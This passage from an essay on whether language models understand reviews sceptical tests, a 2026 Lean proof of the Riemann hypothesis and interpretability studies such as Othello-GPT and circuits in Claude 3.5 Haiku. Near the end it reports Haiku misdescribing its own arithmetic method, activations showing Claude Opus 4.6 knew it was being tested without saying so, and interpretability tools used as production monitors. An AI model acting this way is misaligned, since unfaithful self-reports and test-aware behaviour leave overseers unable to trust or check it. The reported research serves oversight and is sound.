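They also tested whether models were consistent with their own answers. In the first test, a model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later had to say which it was. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and OpenAI's o3-mini less than 2%. In the second test, a model wrote a new question on a topic, answered it and then graded the answer. One model correctly answered that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked the answer wrong. The two tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the second-worst score on the first test and the best on the second, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did well on the first and had the worst score on the second. At least one of the tests must be measuring something besides a grasp of concepts, such as how harshly a model grades.

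The result about definitions is more secure. For these seven models, a correct definition was poor evidence that the model could use the concept, so an exam that relies on definitions would overrate them. They still did far better than chance, which suggests partial understanding on an ability-based account. These rates come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence of how models of late 2026 would do.

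### Long puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, from a team at Apple, became the best-known sceptical test of 2025. One of its four puzzles is the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed. The player may move only one disk at a time and never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Solving the puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so researchers can make it harder by adding disks, without changing the rules.

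Shojaee and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a smaller model derived from R1 on puzzles. All four models write out their reasoning. Each model's accuracy fell to nearly zero when the puzzles passed a certain size, around seven or eight disks for the Tower of Hanoi. Close to that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had room for more. They did no better when the prompt contained the algorithm and they only had to carry it out. The team concluded that these models had not developed general problem-solving abilities.

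Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment's design in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written mostly by Claude Opus. The clearest error concerned River Crossing, a puzzle in which actors and their agents share a small boat and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the test counted the models' answers as failures. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that most models had already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

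Lawsen also argued that models run out of room to list their moves. The table below uses his estimate of ten tokens per move. The last column is hypothetical and assumes that a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% |
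| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | practically zero |

The models could write up to 64,000 tokens, so the limit ruled out a full solution for 13 disks but not for eight. Lawsen concedes that accuracy collapsed well before the limit, and suggests that models chose to cut long lists of moves short. One model did write that it was stopping "to avoid making this too long". But with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40, and cutting a list short does not explain a wrong move.

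When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a working one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs are standard and probably in the training data, so writing one shows little about reasoning. Their objection is reasonable, but it also applies to their own puzzle, since a model could have learned the method for listing the moves from its training data.

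The last column of the table matters more to the dispute than the token limit does. If a model knew the procedure perfectly but made an error on one move in a hundred, its accuracy would seem to collapse between five and nine disks. In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) gave nine kinds of puzzle to six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, and again found that accuracy dropped sharply as the puzzles grew. They take an abrupt drop as a sign of pattern matching because they expect real reasoning to degrade gradually. In interpreting their results, they overlook the effect of accumulated errors, although they note that if each step is correct with probability $p$, a solution of length $L$ succeeds with probability of about $p^L$, which produces a sharp collapse.

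Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, worked this idea out in more detail. Multiplying independent chances did not fit their data well, because a model's errors at different steps are related. They assume instead that small errors in attention build up over a long task until they are large enough to tip the model into a wrong token. This gives a formula for accuracy $a$ on a task of length $c$:

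$$a = \frac{1}{\Gamma(q/2)}\,\gamma\!\left(\frac{q}{2},\, \frac{q}{2rc^2}\right)$$

Here $r$ reflects the rate of noise per token, $q$ is roughly the number of wrong alternatives that compete with the right token, and $\gamma$ and $\Gamma$ are the incomplete and ordinary gamma functions. With $q = 2$ the formula reduces to $a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}$. If $r$ stays fixed at 0.0001, accuracy falls from 98% at a task length of 50 to 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400.

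They tested the formula on eight tasks, including the Tower of Hanoi, using about 200,000 prompts with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The formula fitted most of the results closely but failed completely in one case. They also found some signs that models use inconsistent methods for arithmetic. So a collapse on long, repetitive tasks is weak evidence that a model doesn't grasp the procedure, though it is good evidence that these models were unreliable at carrying it out.

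Accumulating errors cannot explain the failures on River Crossing, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made the 31 moves of the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost perfectly, but went wrong after about four moves of River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web, so they seldom appeared in the models' training data. The difference may also arise because River Crossing requires a search among possible moves, whereas a simple recipe gives each move in the Tower of Hanoi. A model that has learned a recipe for a famous puzzle and searches poorly in a less familiar one would behave this way, which supports the sceptics' view of early-2025 models.

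Scores on hard puzzles have since risen quickly. *Lattice Deduction Transformers* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4-Pro in April 2026 on 200 puzzles from each of three hard sets, and they solved none. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 attempted 50 from each set and solved 54% of the Sudokus, all of the puzzles of a type called Snowflake, and 26% of the mazes. Of its 23 Sudoku failures, 14 came when it reached its output limit, so the earlier argument that models fail because they run out of room still applies. It is hard to call a limit fundamental when it has moved this far in six months, even if every model still fails on puzzles above some size.

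### Good predictions from a bad map

A model can also do a task very well and fail at a closely related one. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers only on turn-by-turn directions for journeys between points in Manhattan, based on records of taxi rides. Given a new start and destination, the models produced a possible route 96% to 99% of the time. A model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time.

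If the models had learned the street map, they should treat two journeys as equivalent once both reach the same intersection with the same destination, because the same turns are available from there. The model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 out of 1 on a test of this. The team uses a game in which players drop disks into seven columns to explain how such a model can still predict the next turn on a route well. If the columns are 1,000 disks tall, a program that picks a column at random makes a legal move in over 99% of positions, even though it has no information about the board.

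They also drew the map that each model's routes implied. It had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist, and Vafa told the Gazette that one model had leapt across Central Park. To check whether a few slips could have caused this, the team added errors to correct routes at the same rate as the models, and the map drawn from those routes was much closer to the real Manhattan.

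The bad map hurt performance when the team introduced detours. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced by another legal one, the model trained on shortest routes completed 69% of its journeys, down from 99%. When the chance was 50%, it completed none. A model trained on random wanderings through the city still completed 97% at the 50% rate. It had seen many more ways of reaching each place and scored better on the tests of its map, though it still treated equivalent journeys differently half the time. The failure therefore depended heavily on the training data and was not a general property of transformers.

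In a second study, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a model that predicts orbits has found the law behind them. The comparison is with Kepler, who described the orbits of planets accurately, and Newton, who explained them with a law that applies to much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them. Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions almost perfectly. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on a planet, and searched for a simple formula that matched its predictions. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, all nonsensical, and three of them didn't include distance. When the researchers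 applied the same procedure to the predictions of a simple method that had the true masses and positions, they recovered Newton's law every time.

The formula was still nonsensical when the team repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, which suggests that the transformer didn't fail only because the original planets were too light for their masses to show in their orbits. A stronger objection is that orbits can be predicted without forces. Kepler did so with ellipses, and training on positions rewards a model for doing the same. The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't imply knowledge of the underlying law, much as the two programs for falling objects suggested, but it doesn't show that a model could never learn the law from other data.

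Both studies used small models that were not trained on English, so their results give little direct evidence about chatbots. The teams also ran limited tests on chatbots. GPT-4, from 2023, solved every puzzle about the seating of three people when the clues allowed only one answer. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it often gave inconsistent answers about what could come next, scoring 0.21 out of 1. In the other study, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given for ten of them but not named, and had to fill in the rest. Most of their answers were poor, even though their training text had included plenty of physics. The test covered only five solar systems, and the prompt never mentioned forces, so the test measured whether the models would identify the relevant law as well as whether they could apply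 it.

The orbit study also measured only a model's behaviour after further training. It found a similar weakness in models trained on the board game Othello, even though other researchers have read the state of the board from such models' activations.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The strongest behavioural evidence on the other side is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released the proof on 20 November 2026. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that he found it with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The day after its release, following several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the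 Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

This proof refutes the claims that language models can only retrieve stored answers and that they can never get beyond their training text. Mathematicians had looked for a proof for more than 160 years, but the theorem was unproved until Claude and Alpöge proved it, so the training data contained no proof to retrieve. That rules out contamination, one of the usual explanations for an impressive score. The computer check rules out the other, a generous examiner, because it does not depend on how fluent or persuasive the text is.

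Small errors need not ruin a long chain of reasoning, at least when a model works with a checker. If the model had only one attempt, one bad step in 17 million lines would be fatal. But a model that writes in Lean can have each part checked and repair what the checker rejects, so its errors don't have to accumulate. This is weaker evidence about how reliable the model is without a checker, which is what the Tower of Hanoi tests measured.

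A more careful sceptic can accept all of this and still hold that the model combined familiar techniques, each close to something in its training data. The proof alone cannot rule that out. But mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques, and if interpolation can produce a proof that nobody had managed to construct, then saying that a model only interpolates no longer implies that its abilities are very limited. For that claim to mean something, the sceptic would have to name a result that interpolation could not produce.

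The proof also does not change the findings of Mancoridis and colleagues. It covers both the Riemann hypothesis and the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a wider family of functions. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Michael Rubinstein reports computer checks that confirmed both results, and a later version of the proof with only 76,000 lines. If a person proved the Riemann hypothesis, we would assume that they could explain the ideas, apply them elsewhere and say what would go wrong if one assumption changed. That assumption is based on what people are like. A model might prove the theorem and fail at some of these things, so a correct proof doesn't show whether Claude could explain why the theorem is true. Competence in number theory also doesn't imply that a model has a coherent map of Manhattan.

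It is also unclear how to divide the credit. Alpöge guided the approach and Lean checked the steps, so the achievement belongs first to Alpöge, Claude and Lean together, although Alpöge's account suggests that Claude contributed more towards the end. The result also doesn't answer Searle's argument. Lean accepts or rejects a proof purely by the form of its symbols, and nobody thinks that Lean understands prime numbers. Searle would say the same of a program that writes such proofs. Someone with an ability-based account of understanding would disagree, because finding a proof takes an ability that checking one does not.

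### Tasks with answers that a computer can check

Mathematics in Lean may be an unusually favourable case. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) that there is a "growing chasm" between what AI achieves on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. They still call the technology transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly.

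There are good reasons to expect such a gap. When a computer can check the answers, developers can reinforce correct ones automatically during training, and a model can try a problem many times and keep the answer that passes. No program can check in the same way whether an essay is insightful or a research plan is worth following. If Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan are right, the proof shows what models can do where feedback is quick and exact, and it would be a mistake to infer the same ability where feedback is slow or disputed.

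On an ability-based account, a gap of this kind would mean that understanding has to be assessed one area at a time. It would not show that models lack understanding in the areas where they do well. People also learn faster with good feedback, and a chess player's skill is real even though every game has a clear result.

Whether a program can check the answers does not fully explain where models succeed. A program can check a route through a maze as easily as a step in a Lean proof, but Claude Opus 5.5 solved only about a quarter of the hard mazes. Many of the questions that Mancoridis and colleagues asked also had definite answers, and the models of the time got them wrong.

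## What has been found inside models that bears on understanding?

When LOOK-UP and EQUATION give the same answers, the only way to tell them apart is to inspect the programs. Researchers can now partly inspect neural networks in this way. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the results to argue that language models have something comparable to human understanding, which they divide into three tiers. They take understanding to be a grasp of how things are connected, and each tier is a kind of connection. Conceptual understanding connects the many forms in which one thing can appear, such as a bridge's name, its nickname and a photograph of it. State-of-the-world understanding connects concepts into facts and keeps track of facts that change. Principled understanding replaces a collection of facts with a rule from which they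 follow.

They don't claim that models always work at the highest tier, because the same model may recite memorised text in one answer and apply a rule in the next. They therefore ask which mechanism produced a particular answer rather than which tier language models as a class belong to.

### Concepts: the Golden Gate Bridge

Most individual numbers in a model's activations seem to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles. Two such features interfere slightly, which does little harm if they rarely occur in the same text. But superposition also means that researchers can't detect a concept by looking at one number.

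Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to separate the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network, which they trained on activations from halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a mid-sized Anthropic model of early 2024. It approximates each list of activations $x$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is zero or positive, and $b$ is a constant. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

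$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction. The second penalises active features, so the autoencoder has to describe each token with only a few of them. The largest autoencoder had about 34 million features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Roughly 65% of the 34 million never became active in a sample of ten million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

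One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Beckmann and Queloz separate three things researchers need to establish about it. One is sensitivity, which means that the feature is active when the bridge comes up. According to Anthropic's summary of its work, the feature responded to English mentions of the name and to discussions in Japanese, Chinese and Greek. It also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the team had trained the autoencoder only on text.

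The feature is specific if it responds to this one bridge rather than to bridges or landmarks in general. Templeton and colleagues collected about 1,000 texts that activated the feature and had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score each from 0 (unrelated to the bridge) to 3 (a clean match). The texts that activated the feature strongly all scored high. Some that activated it weakly were about other monuments, similar bridges or nearby tourist attractions.

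The third test was steering, in which researchers set a feature to a chosen strength and let the model write. When asked about its physical form, Claude normally answered that it had none. When researchers fixed the Golden Gate Bridge feature at ten times its highest natural value, Claude answered "I am the Golden Gate Bridge" and described its own suspension cables.

The feature may be less specific to the bridge than its name suggests. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes by another researcher who trains sparse autoencoders, points out that by the team's own scores the feature is irrelevant to the bridge at its median activation. Judging by eye from the published graph, the name fits fewer than 10% of the cases in which the feature is active. A reply to the notes says that weak activations do affect the model's output, but less than strong ones. The same problem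 with a feature that responds to errors in code would cause many false alarms in a monitor that raised one whenever the feature was active.

Other features are less clear than this one. According to *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), just under half of the autoencoder's units seem interpretable, and that figure depends on Claude's own interpretations. The features may also depend on the autoencoder as much as on the model. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* compared 22 safety-related features from the smallest autoencoder, which had a million features, with the published list from the largest and found counterparts for only seven. That list was probably incomplete, so the true overlap may be higher.

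The findings are hard to explain if a model works only on strings of words. For example, a feature for transit infrastructure responded to trains, ferries, tunnels and even wormholes, although a phrase about a wormhole shares few words with one about a ferry.

### States of the world: a board game and a row of boxes

To represent a fact such as the Golden Gate Bridge's location in San Francisco, a model needs a link between two concepts. Beckmann and Queloz place most such links in the feed-forward layers, where a single learned weight could in principle activate a "San Francisco" feature whenever the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active. Facts that change during a text are harder to track, because the model has to work out the current state from a series of events.

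The best-known case is a small transformer called Othello-GPT, which Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) describe in *Emergent World Representations*. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. The team trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million random games. The input was only a list of moves, with each square represented by an arbitrary token, so it did not describe the board or the discs' colours.

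The network's top prediction was an illegal move in about 0.01% of cases. Memorised games can't explain this low error rate. The team chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data, and the error rate on such games was still only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read the colour of the disc on each square from the activations. Linear probes did badly, but probes with an extra layer were wrong on just 1.7% of squares, compared with 26.2% when the network was untrained. If the more complicated probes had been computing the board position themselves instead of reading it from the activations, they would have done well on the untrained network too.

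The intervention is the strongest part of the study. Li, Hopkins and colleagues altered the network's activations until the probe classified one disc as the opposite colour, without changing the list of moves. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.68 errors per position without the intervention and 0.12 with it. The intervention worked equally well on positions that no legal game can reach, for which the network cannot have stored any continuation.

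In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023), Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg explained why the simple probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, not whether it is black or white. Once the researchers labelled the discs as the mover's or the opponent's, linear probes read the board almost perfectly. People describe the game in terms of black and white, but the legal moves depend on which discs are the mover's own. Negative results from probes can mislead, since the first team could easily have concluded that the network had no simple code for the board.

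*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024) found that the network computes its accurate picture of the board with many local rules, rather than with anything like the rulebook. One such rule might be that if a player has just taken a certain square and the two squares beside it are occupied, those two discs probably now belong to that player.

Language models trained on ordinary text also keep track of things, though in ways that look less like a picture. Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, gave versions of the 7-billion-weight Llama a list of boxes and their contents and asked what one of the boxes held. The circuit they found locates the box in the list, passes on its position, and fetches the object from that position. Further training on arithmetic made the model better at the task by improving the same circuit.

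*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025) examines a harder problem, in which objects move. The model must work out the order of several objects after a series of swaps, as with cups on a table. Each model learned one of two methods. In one, the model combines neighbouring swaps, then combines the results, and so on, so that eight swaps take three rounds instead of eight steps, which suits a network with a fixed number of layers. In the other, the model first uses whether the number of swaps is odd or even to rule out half the possible orders, leaving 60 of 120 for five cups, and then narrows down the rest. Neither method follows the swaps one at a time, as a person watching the cups would.

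### Principles: addition on a clock face

According to Beckmann and Queloz, a researcher discovered grokking after going on holiday and leaving a training run on. The network had long since memorised its training examples but still failed on all others, and with further training it began to get the others right.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what one such network does. They trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers on a clock face with 113 positions, using 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. From its weights, they found that the network treats each number as an angle and adds two numbers by turning through one angle and then the other.

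An ordinary clock face with 12 positions is enough to show how this works. Each hour is 30°, so 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The network has the cosine and sine of each:

| Number | Angle | Cosine | Sine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 270° | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 150° | −0.866 | 0.5 |

Two identities from school trigonometry give the cosine and sine of the total angle:

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos a \cos b - \sin a \sin b = 0 + 0.5 = 0.5$$

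$$\sin(a+b) = \sin a \cos b + \cos a \sin b = 0.866 + 0 = 0.866$$

These are the cosine and sine of 60°, which is two o'clock. To turn this into an answer, the network gives every candidate $c$ a score of $\cos(a+b-c)$, which is highest when $c$ is at the same angle as the sum. The score for 2 is 1, but the score for 3 is 0.866, which is uncomfortably close. The network therefore repeats the calculation at several speeds of rotation. On a second dial that turns five times as fast, each hour is 150°, and the near misses on the first dial are far apart:

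| Candidate answer | First dial | Second dial | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.866 | −0.866 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The correct answer now leads the runner-up by 1 instead of 0.134. The network that Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied used five frequencies. When they erased any one of them from its calculations, its answers got much worse, but erasing other frequencies did no harm.

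The change inside the network was more gradual than the jump in its test scores. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 passes through them, but its scores on new sums rose sharply only after about 9,400. In between, the trigonometric circuit was already growing while the memorised answers still dominated the output. Training penalised large weights, which favours a compact method over thousands of stored sums, and the memorised answers eventually faded.

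Of the two programs for falling objects, the network began like LOOK-UP and ended like EQUATION. It came to answer the 70% of sums it had never seen, which anyone who says that networks can only interpolate between stored examples has to explain. But the principle it learned covers very little, because the 113 numbers are arbitrary tokens to the network and it has no use for them outside this one operation. The task also doesn't dictate the method. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks sometimes learn a different procedure for the same sums.

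### Recall, rhyme and addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Findings from toy networks are weak evidence about chatbots unless researchers find similar things in chatbots too. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's small commercial model of late 2024, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku's feed-forward layers using 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and traced which features influence which on a given prompt. The resulting diagram is a hypothesis about Haiku, which they tested by changing activations in Haiku itself.

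Given a prompt for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku answers "Austin". It could have reached this in two steps (Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin) or from a memorised association between Dallas and Austin. The diagram contained both routes. When the researchers suppressed the features for Dallas, Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, it continued with something that was not a capital. They also replaced the Texas features with California features from a prompt about Oakland, leaving "Dallas" in the text, and Haiku answered "Sacramento". Memorised association alone can't explain that answer, because nothing links Dallas to Sacramento except the step through the state.

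In a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", Haiku ended the second with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, and they influenced the words in the middle of the second line as well as the last one. This surprised the team, who had expected Haiku to compose the line word by word and look for a rhyme at the end. In 25 other poems, the researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break. In 70% of cases, Haiku ended the line with the inserted word and changed the rest of the line to fit. The team found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, so either Haiku doesn't always plan its rhymes this way or the tools don't always detect it.

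So a model that produces one token at a time can still choose a token to set up one that comes several words later. The training objective favors this, because a rhyme is easier to predict if the line has been leading up to it.

Haiku adds 36 and 59 using two sets of features in parallel. One estimates that the answer is near 92, while the other computes that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5. When the researchers asked Haiku how it had got the answer, it wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is the correct method taught in school, but Haiku hadn't used it. Haiku learned to give this explanation from training on human explanations, and learned the method it actually used from training on correct sums.

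The mistake shows that a model's explanation of its answer is poor evidence of how the model produced it. Haiku may still understand addition, since people are often wrong about their own mental processes too.

The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that did not set an addition problem. One example was a table of astronomical observations, where a period of about 39 minutes that began at minute 6 had to end at minute 45. Another was citations of a journal, where the volume number and the founding date together give the year of publication. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Haiku had to detect that these texts called for addition, and the researchers could not explain how it does so.

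### One rule or many rules of thumb

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) take a more deflationary view of arithmetic in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. In several open models, including two versions of Llama 3, they traced correct answers to a small set of neurons, each of which responds to a simple numerical pattern. One neuron might be active when the result lies between 150 and 180, another when the first number is even. Each neuron raises the probability of answers that fit its pattern, and together they usually make the right answer the most probable. They call this a bag of heuristics and argue that the models neither carry out a general algorithm nor simply recall stored sums.

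In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied some of the same models. They found that the models encode a number as a point on a helix, with several dials like those of the small network and a straight axis for size, and that adding two numbers involves rotating the dials.

The two descriptions are more similar than they sound. The last digit of a number is its position on a dial with ten places, so a neuron that responds to results ending in 5 could fit either description. They imply different results on unfamiliar sums, because a general procedure should extend to larger numbers, whereas rules of thumb tied to particular ranges should fail beyond the range of the training examples. Haiku's method has elements of both, because it uses a memorised table of one-digit sums as part of a process that no memorised table could carry out alone.

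Much human competence is also a collection of partial methods that check one another, so understanding may not require a single rule. Someone who rejects 36 + 59 = 85 because the answer ought to be over 90 is using a rough estimate, and we wouldn't conclude from this that they don't understand addition.

### From a structure to a representation

Finding a state that correlates with the Golden Gate Bridge does not show that the state is about the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz raise the objection themselves that any system that compresses text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with whatever produced the text. They reply that for a state to be about something, the system must also use the information in a way that explains its success at a task, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. These conditions are much like Mollo and Millière's.

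Steering meets the condition about use less clearly than they suggest. It shows that a direction can change the output when researchers amplify it to ten times its natural maximum. Making a model claim to be a bridge doesn't show that the feature helps it succeed at a task, and amplification that strong might work through mechanisms that ordinary text never activates. A more direct test is to remove a feature at its normal strength and see whether the model loses an ability. The reply to *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that Templeton and colleagues did this with their feature for errors in code. Without the feature, the model continued faulty code as though it were correct.

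Othello-GPT does better on this condition. When researchers changed one disc in the board state encoded in its activations, the network predicted moves that were legal on the changed board, so the state affects behaviour as information about a board should. The state can also be wrong in a clear sense. After the intervention, it no longer matched the game the network had been given, and the altered state accounts for each wrong prediction. On Mollo and Millière's account, this is a genuine error, because training kept the state because it tracks the board, which helps the network predict legal moves.

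Something that meets all three conditions represents a thing, but that is less than understanding it. LOOK-UP's entries meet the conditions because they carry information about falls, affect its answers and can be wrong. Model-based accounts also require the right connections among representations. The board in Othello-GPT and the dials in the clock-face network have these connections, though each covers a tiny subject. To show that the Golden Gate Bridge feature has them, researchers would have to show that it leads to the right conclusions about the bridge's location, length and colour, and not only to talk about the bridge.

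### How far a circuit reaches

A circuit found on one task may not be available for another. Vafa and Chang's team found that Othello models, after further training on a new task, tended to treat different boards alike if the boards allowed the same next moves. This is compatible with the probe results, since a network can encode the whole board and still build a new skill on only part of it. But it means that a network with a world model won't necessarily use it flexibly, and flexible use is what makes world models valuable to people. Templeton and colleagues, discussing the deception features they found, similarly distinguish between having a concept of lying, being able to lie and actually lying.

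The swaps in Haiku give some idea of how widely a circuit applies. Replacing Texas with another American state easily changed the answer. When the researchers inserted features for places that were not American states, they had to strengthen them before the answer changed, which suggests that the circuit fits states better than territories in general. When Haiku was prompted for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, 20 of the 27 features in the shared part of the circuit were active in all three languages. Inserting synonym features from an English prompt made Haiku produce a synonym in the other two languages, though these features also had to be strengthened, to about four to six times their normal value.

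Crude mechanisms often work alongside better ones, as the two routes from Dallas to Austin did. When both lead to the same answer, there is no single answer to whether the model reasoned or remembered. The distinction matters when they conflict, for example in a story where Texas has moved its capital to Houston. A model could have a working circuit for combining facts and still answer "Austin" because the memorised association is stronger. This would explain how a model can define a concept correctly and then misuse it, as the models that Mancoridis and colleagues tested did, although nobody has traced those failures to competing circuits.

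For the same reason, finding one impressive mechanism in a model does not show that its other answers can be trusted. Beckmann and Queloz argue that a correct explanation from a person is usually a sign that the person will also get the next case right, but that it is a weaker sign from a model that switches between mechanisms.

### How much researchers can explain

Lindsey and colleagues reported in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases it captured only a small fraction of what happened inside the model. Their replacement model copied Haiku's attention patterns without explaining them, so when a feature worked by changing where the model attends, the diagram missed it.

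Interpretability researchers have since become less ambitious about explaining models completely. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had turned from reverse-engineering models to more practical problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, whose team had originally aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully. A complete account has proved difficult to reach, but researchers are having more success turning activations into readable text. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor models in production, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

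*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced one of these tools, the natural language autoencoder. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both for an accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions pointed to cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, though it hadn't written this. Because training rewards descriptions for being useful to the second copy and not for being true, the team checked its findings by other methods. Even a true description identifies only the information present at one point in the network, so it explains less than a circuit does.

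Some researchers still pursue detailed explanation. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that superposition was largely a misreading of early evidence and that researchers can study neurons directly. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, and estimates that about 90% of these halves in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, have one main function, with 2% to 4% not yet understood. A project he began at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable. He presents his view as a working hypothesis, and the 90% figure depends on what counts as one function. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, his companion paper with Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), also finds that neurons are predictable and can be described concisely. If they are right, sparse autoencoders were an unnecessary step. But explaining a model's answer requires knowing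 how thousands of neurons combine, as well as what each one responds to.

Models are getting harder to follow from what they write. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so more of the processing that might count as understanding happens in its activations.

A successful intervention, such as the one that changed a model's answer from Austin to Sacramento, is good evidence that the model has a certain structure and uses it on that prompt. Because these methods have gaps, a failed search is much weaker evidence that the structure is missing. The first probes of Othello-GPT failed because they were trained to detect black and white pieces, and researchers could search for the wrong features in many more ways in a model several hundred thousand times larger.

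## Do language models exercise judgement?

People exercise judgement when they use relevant reasons to decide a question that no rule settles, such as whether an unfamiliar news site deserves trust or which of two illnesses better explains a patient's symptoms. A rule does settle what 36 plus 59 is, so adding them doesn't require judgement.

### Matching experts, having reasons and caring

The least demanding standard for judgement is agreement with experts. By this standard, a model has good judgement if its ratings of a thousand news sites match those of professional raters, regardless of how it produced them.

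Under a stricter standard, the reasons for a verdict also matter. An intern who had memorised the professionals' ratings would match them perfectly, but she could not rate a site that opened this morning. Another intern might check whether a site corrects its mistakes and names its owner. She would sometimes get a site wrong, but her reasons would bear on reliability.

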